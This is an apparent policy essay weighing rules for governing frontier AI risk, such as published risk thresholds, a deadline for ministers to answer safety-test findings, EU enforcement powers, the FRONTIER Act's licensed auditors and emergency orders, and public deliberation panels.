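Ministers have little reason to say how much risk from AI they accept unless a rule makes them. A good rule would name the person who decides and make that person give public reasons. It would also have to work when there is little evidence and keep pace with developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months, so a six-month procedure would have ended too late.

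The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, contains several of the proposed rules. In August one of its sponsors was pressing for a committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee in September (*FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

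### Limits that a government sets in advance

A government could state how much risk from AI is too much, as regulators do for reactors and workplaces. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A risk threshold limits the chance of a given harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help.

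They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They also think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

Deriving one from the other is difficult. Suppose that 200 criminal groups would each use a model for one serious attack a year. To keep the chance of at least one success to 1%, each attempt must succeed no more than about once in 20,000 times:

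1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

Testers would need about 60,000 attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against its hardest network 12 times. If only 20 groups would try, rather than 200, 6,000 attempts without a success would be enough, but no laboratory test can show which number is right.

Figures for reactors and workplaces rest on better evidence than figures for AI. Safety regulators can count deaths on building sites. Reactor engineers have hardly any severe accidents to count, but they know how often pumps and valves fail. AI risk is harder to estimate because attackers search for the weakest point in a safety system, and a developer may release a new model before anyone has learned how criminals used the last one.

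If a government publishes a limit of 1%, officials may therefore treat a guess about criminals as a measurement. The limit would make a poor pass mark, but it is still useful as a statement of values that testers can work towards and critics can dispute.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives another reason to publish a trigger. In experiments where players must each contribute to prevent a catastrophe, cooperation collapses if they don't know where the danger point lies, even among players who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will contribute. A government can tell developers when it will act, even though it cannot tell them exactly when a model becomes dangerous. Badly chosen triggers cause problems too, since false alarms create pressure to relax the standard and missed ones let harm build up.

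Thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

The bill does answer part of the value question. It defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is permissive. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass even with a one in ten chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The standard also doesn't depend on who benefits and who is harmed. Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds,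 as they do now.

### A deadline for answering a test result

A duty to respond can take effect before anyone agrees on a limit. In the hypothetical case from the first section, the minister waits for clearer science while the model stays on sale. The law could instead require the institute, the developer and the minister each to publish something by a set date.

Suppose also that the institute used the test described earlier, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 5% of such models are dangerous, the test flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones out of every 1,000. A flagged model then has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 135).

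| Day | Who publishes | What they have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Institute | The finding; the 30% estimate; how it changes if 2% of such models are dangerous (14%) or 10% are (47%); how staff counted borderline results |
| 14 | Developer | Whether it accepts the finding, what it will repair, and why the model should stay on sale meanwhile |
| 21 | Institute | Whether the repairs change its estimate |
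| 30 | Minister | Her ruling, the highest risk she would accept, her reasons, and a date for reviewing the ruling |

If the repairs change nothing, the institute's estimate limits what the minister can plausibly say on day 30. By the cut-off formula, delay is better at an estimate of 30% for anyone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as bad as delaying a safe one (95 ÷ 40). To leave the model on sale, she has to argue that releasing a dangerous model is less harmful than that, relative to delaying a safe one, or that the estimate is too high. She can still put off her ruling, but only as an ordinary delay, with a date and a reason for accepting the risk until then.

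If she has no legal power to stop sales, she has to say so and say whether she will ask parliament for that power. A country without a testing law, such as Britain, could therefore adopt this duty straight away.

If she misses the deadline, making her explain herself to a parliamentary committee seems proportionate for most findings. Suspending sales until she rules would punish the developer for her delay. She might also reply on time but say nothing of substance, so the law should specify what the reply must contain, whether or not she agrees with the institute. The number of replies would be manageable, since the British institute has tested just over 30 models in about three years.

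A more serious danger is that developers now sharing models voluntarily and in confidence may stop if a bad result leads to a public ruling. The law could discourage refusal by requiring the institute to announce that it had no access, and the minister to rule anyway. She should not simply assume the usual 5% in that case, because developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to refuse.

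### Powers over developers

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

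Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, so it can act on thin evidence. The Commission "may" then use its powers, but it has no deadline for deciding and does not have to publish its reasons if it does nothing. It could study an alert indefinitely while the model stayed on sale. Requiring the Commission to respond would close this gap without giving it new powers.

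The most modest American proposal is to put the federal testing institute, CAISI, into law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million for the institute, compared with $100 million in an earlier draft of a wider law. A statute would make the institute harder for a president to abolish, but it wouldn't require anyone to act on the institute's findings.

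The bill also requires a study of whether to move the institute out of the standards agency that houses it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's mission is to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. Moving the institute might reduce that conflict, but it would not establish who has the authority to rule on a dangerous model.

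Other proposals would make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, proposed a federal testing role in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Compulsory testing would end the reliance on developers granting access voluntarily, at least for American developers, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a bad result.

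### Private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would give much of that judgement to government-licensed private auditors. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. IAPP's *A View from DC* traces the idea of compulsory outside audits to an Illinois bill, which the sponsors expanded in an earlier draft.

The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions met the standard that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to carry out any recommendations, and the auditor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. The developer would also have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If a model changed so much that an earlier finding no longer held, the auditor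 would have to report again within a week.

So the developer must respond fairly quickly. The Under Secretary would receive the auditor's report, but nothing in the House of Representatives bill requires her to respond to it or rule on it. An unfavourable report would not in itself stop a release, and the bill leaves the question of when corrective action is mandatory to later regulations.

If such a model causes a disaster, the developer can say that a licensed auditor reviewed it, the auditor can say that it only gave an opinion, and the Under Secretary can say that her job was to license auditors. The question of whether the benefits justified the risk would have gone to a private firm, adding a third party to the circular deference.

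Victims could rarely hold the auditor responsible in court. The bill protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection may be justified, because few firms would audit these models if one disaster could bankrupt them. An auditor could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short.

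Capture by industry is also a danger. The developer chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor might lose clients. Applicants for a licence would also propose their own test methods. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on the auditors' independence. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the plan. A company may prefer one predictable law to sudden interventions like those of June 2026, so OpenAI's support does not show that the bill is weak.

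The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the president's executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for closer review and decides which models meet it. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. They have less to gain, because their contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The same centres could audit models under the FRONTIER Act. Independent experts may be scarce elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that most computer science academics had at some point worked for large technology companies or accepted their money.

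### Emergency orders

The Center for American Progress is deeply suspicious of the Trump administration's control over AI models, but it accepts that a president may need a clear power to temporarily restrict a model. It wants the law to require disclosure, allow companies to go to court and perhaps let Congress overturn an order.

The FRONTIER Act contains most of these safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce alone could restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and it would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and it could challenge a final order in court.

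The bill sets out who decides and for how long more clearly than any other American proposal. Its main weakness is in the first 45 days. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order was issued. An order as short as the 12-day restriction on GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 could therefore begin and end without the public seeing a reason for it. Publishing a short summary of each provisional order would correct this without giving details to attackers.

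The power would also be open to political misuse. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The bill sets no minimum probability, which means many models that are good at hacking might qualify. A secretary could restrict one company's model and leave a similar one from a friendlier company on sale. Written reasons would make this easier to challenge. A technical assessment would help more, but the bill requires one for a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for it, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by never publishing any.

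The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would probably rule out export controls, which the Commerce Department used for this purpose in June. The bill would do less to limit informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has no order to challenge.

The deadlines favour developers. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to reply. If a developer asks the secretary to lift an order, the secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress could correct this by requiring the secretary to answer auditors' referrals too, in much less than 14 days.

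In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a second bill, which would give a similar power to a different official. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

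If Congress passed both bills unchanged, each secretary might expect the other to deal with a model that had escaped control. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might also cancel the power granted by the other bill. Congress would need to choose one official or specify which of them acts first.

### Rules that make developers produce evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI would also have to summarise the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Rules like these suit a field with little evidence because they produce more of it, and they keep pace with releases because each release triggers a report. But they do not specify who must decide what the evidence justifies.

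The evidence may also be poor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. A developer that reconstructs its reasoning after an accident can leave out the doubts its staff had beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar plan from OpenAI has a more basic problem, because its tests for severe risks and its outside audits rely on methods nobody has yet developed. An audit without an agreed method may reassure people more than it should. But if Congress waited for good methods before requiring any tests, developers would have less reason to help create them.

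Timing is also a problem. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for auditors, and developers could wait a year after she licensed the first auditor before hiring theirs. If everyone used all the time allowed, audits would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names statutes in California, New York and Illinois as examples. Because the bill sets no later date for overriding them, some state duties could lapse up to a year before federal ones replaced them.

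Mengesha proposes that officials also produce evidence of their own intentions. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in a registry before any crisis. Each organisation would state in its plan what would trigger action, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

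This is one of the few proposals that would put a government's response on record before the test results came in. In the model of the deadlock, both sides would be moving first. But Mengesha would allow the plans to stay confidential among the participants. A power company has good reasons to hide its defences, but an agency's promise to rule within a month is no use to an attacker. If that promise stayed secret, the public could not tell whether the agency had kept it.

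Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose evidence. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A developer that expects to defend its decisions in court has good reason to document them. But a court hears such a case only after someone has been harmed, and it judges the developer, not the official who allowed the release.

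### Asking the public

A minister could not learn from any of these rules what level of risk the public would accept. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that risk-based rules can leave open which values are at risk and can lead regulators into "hands-off deference" to companies' choices. They want public participation throughout the development and use of AI. Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior official, so the article is partly a defence of her own work. It makes a general case for participation but does not propose a way to set an acceptable level of risk.

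A government could do that by inviting a few hundred randomly chosen people to hear from opposing experts over several weekends. The participants could compare concrete choices, such as whether a model that helps companies repair their software should go on sale if there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is dangerous. The experts would first explain what "dangerous" means. Asking participants for a percentage would probably fail, because few people have one in mind.

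Suppose most of them would accept a chance of 1 in 200 but refuse 1 in 50. Their cut-off then lies between 0.5% and 2%. By the cut-off formula, they regard releasing a dangerous model as between 49 and 199 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Because this range comes from their choices, the minister could use it to set a limit or defend a ruling without anyone having to invent a figure.

The answers would depend on the wording. A panel that heard first about medical research might accept more risk than one that heard first about blackouts, so opposing sides should approve the briefing. The process would also take months, which is too slow for individual releases but fast enough to revise a general standard every year or two. A panel in one country also cannot consent for people elsewhere who might suffer from the same attack.

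Ministers might also start saying they are "following the public", as they once said they were following the science. Ministers who convene a panel should say that the decision is theirs, as Ruckelshaus did in Tacoma, and publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting the panel's view.

### Which rules need each other

The table applies the same questions to each rule, taking the American ones as the FRONTIER Act would write them.

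| Rule | Names who decides? | Forces public reasons? | Works on thin evidence? | Keeps pace with releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government risk limit | Yes, for the general standard | Only if the law asks for them | Yes as a statement of values, no as a pass mark | Yes, but capability limits need frequent revision |
| Duty to respond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within about a month |
| EU enforcement powers | Yes, the Commission | Not for inaction | Yes for alerts, less so for orders | No deadline after an alert |
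| Licensed auditors | No | From the developer only | Partly; methods are immature | Partly; every six months, sooner after major changes |
| Emergency orders | Yes, the secretary | For final orders only | Yes | Yes |
| Duties to produce evidence | No | From the developer only | Yes | Yes |
| Public deliberation | No | Only if the minister must reply | Yes | No |

Auditors, evidence rules and public panels still leave no one answerable for AI risk if a government adopts them alone. Each gives officials more advice, so an official who wants to avoid a decision can wait for one more report. Establishing the testing institute in law has the same limitation.

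The duty to respond works against circular deference because every report gives a named person a deadline to answer it. This duty depends on the other rules. If developers don't have to produce evidence, the institute may have nothing to report, and if the minister has no emergency power, she may only be able to explain why she cannot act. A published limit makes her reasons easier to check, because people can compare her ruling with the standard she had already set.

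Some combinations of rules could do harm. If officials gained an emergency power before they had any duty to give reasons, they could control releases without explaining themselves, as they did in June 2026. Compulsory audits without a duty on officials could leave the public worse informed than no audits would, if people mistook a licensed auditor's opinion for a government ruling.

A government that can pass only one of these rules soon should probably start with the duty to respond. It costs little, and a minister can comply while the science is unsettled. The first replies may be poor, but they can still show parliament which rule to pass next, for example if a minister has to write that she cannot stop a dangerous model or does not know how much risk she would accept.
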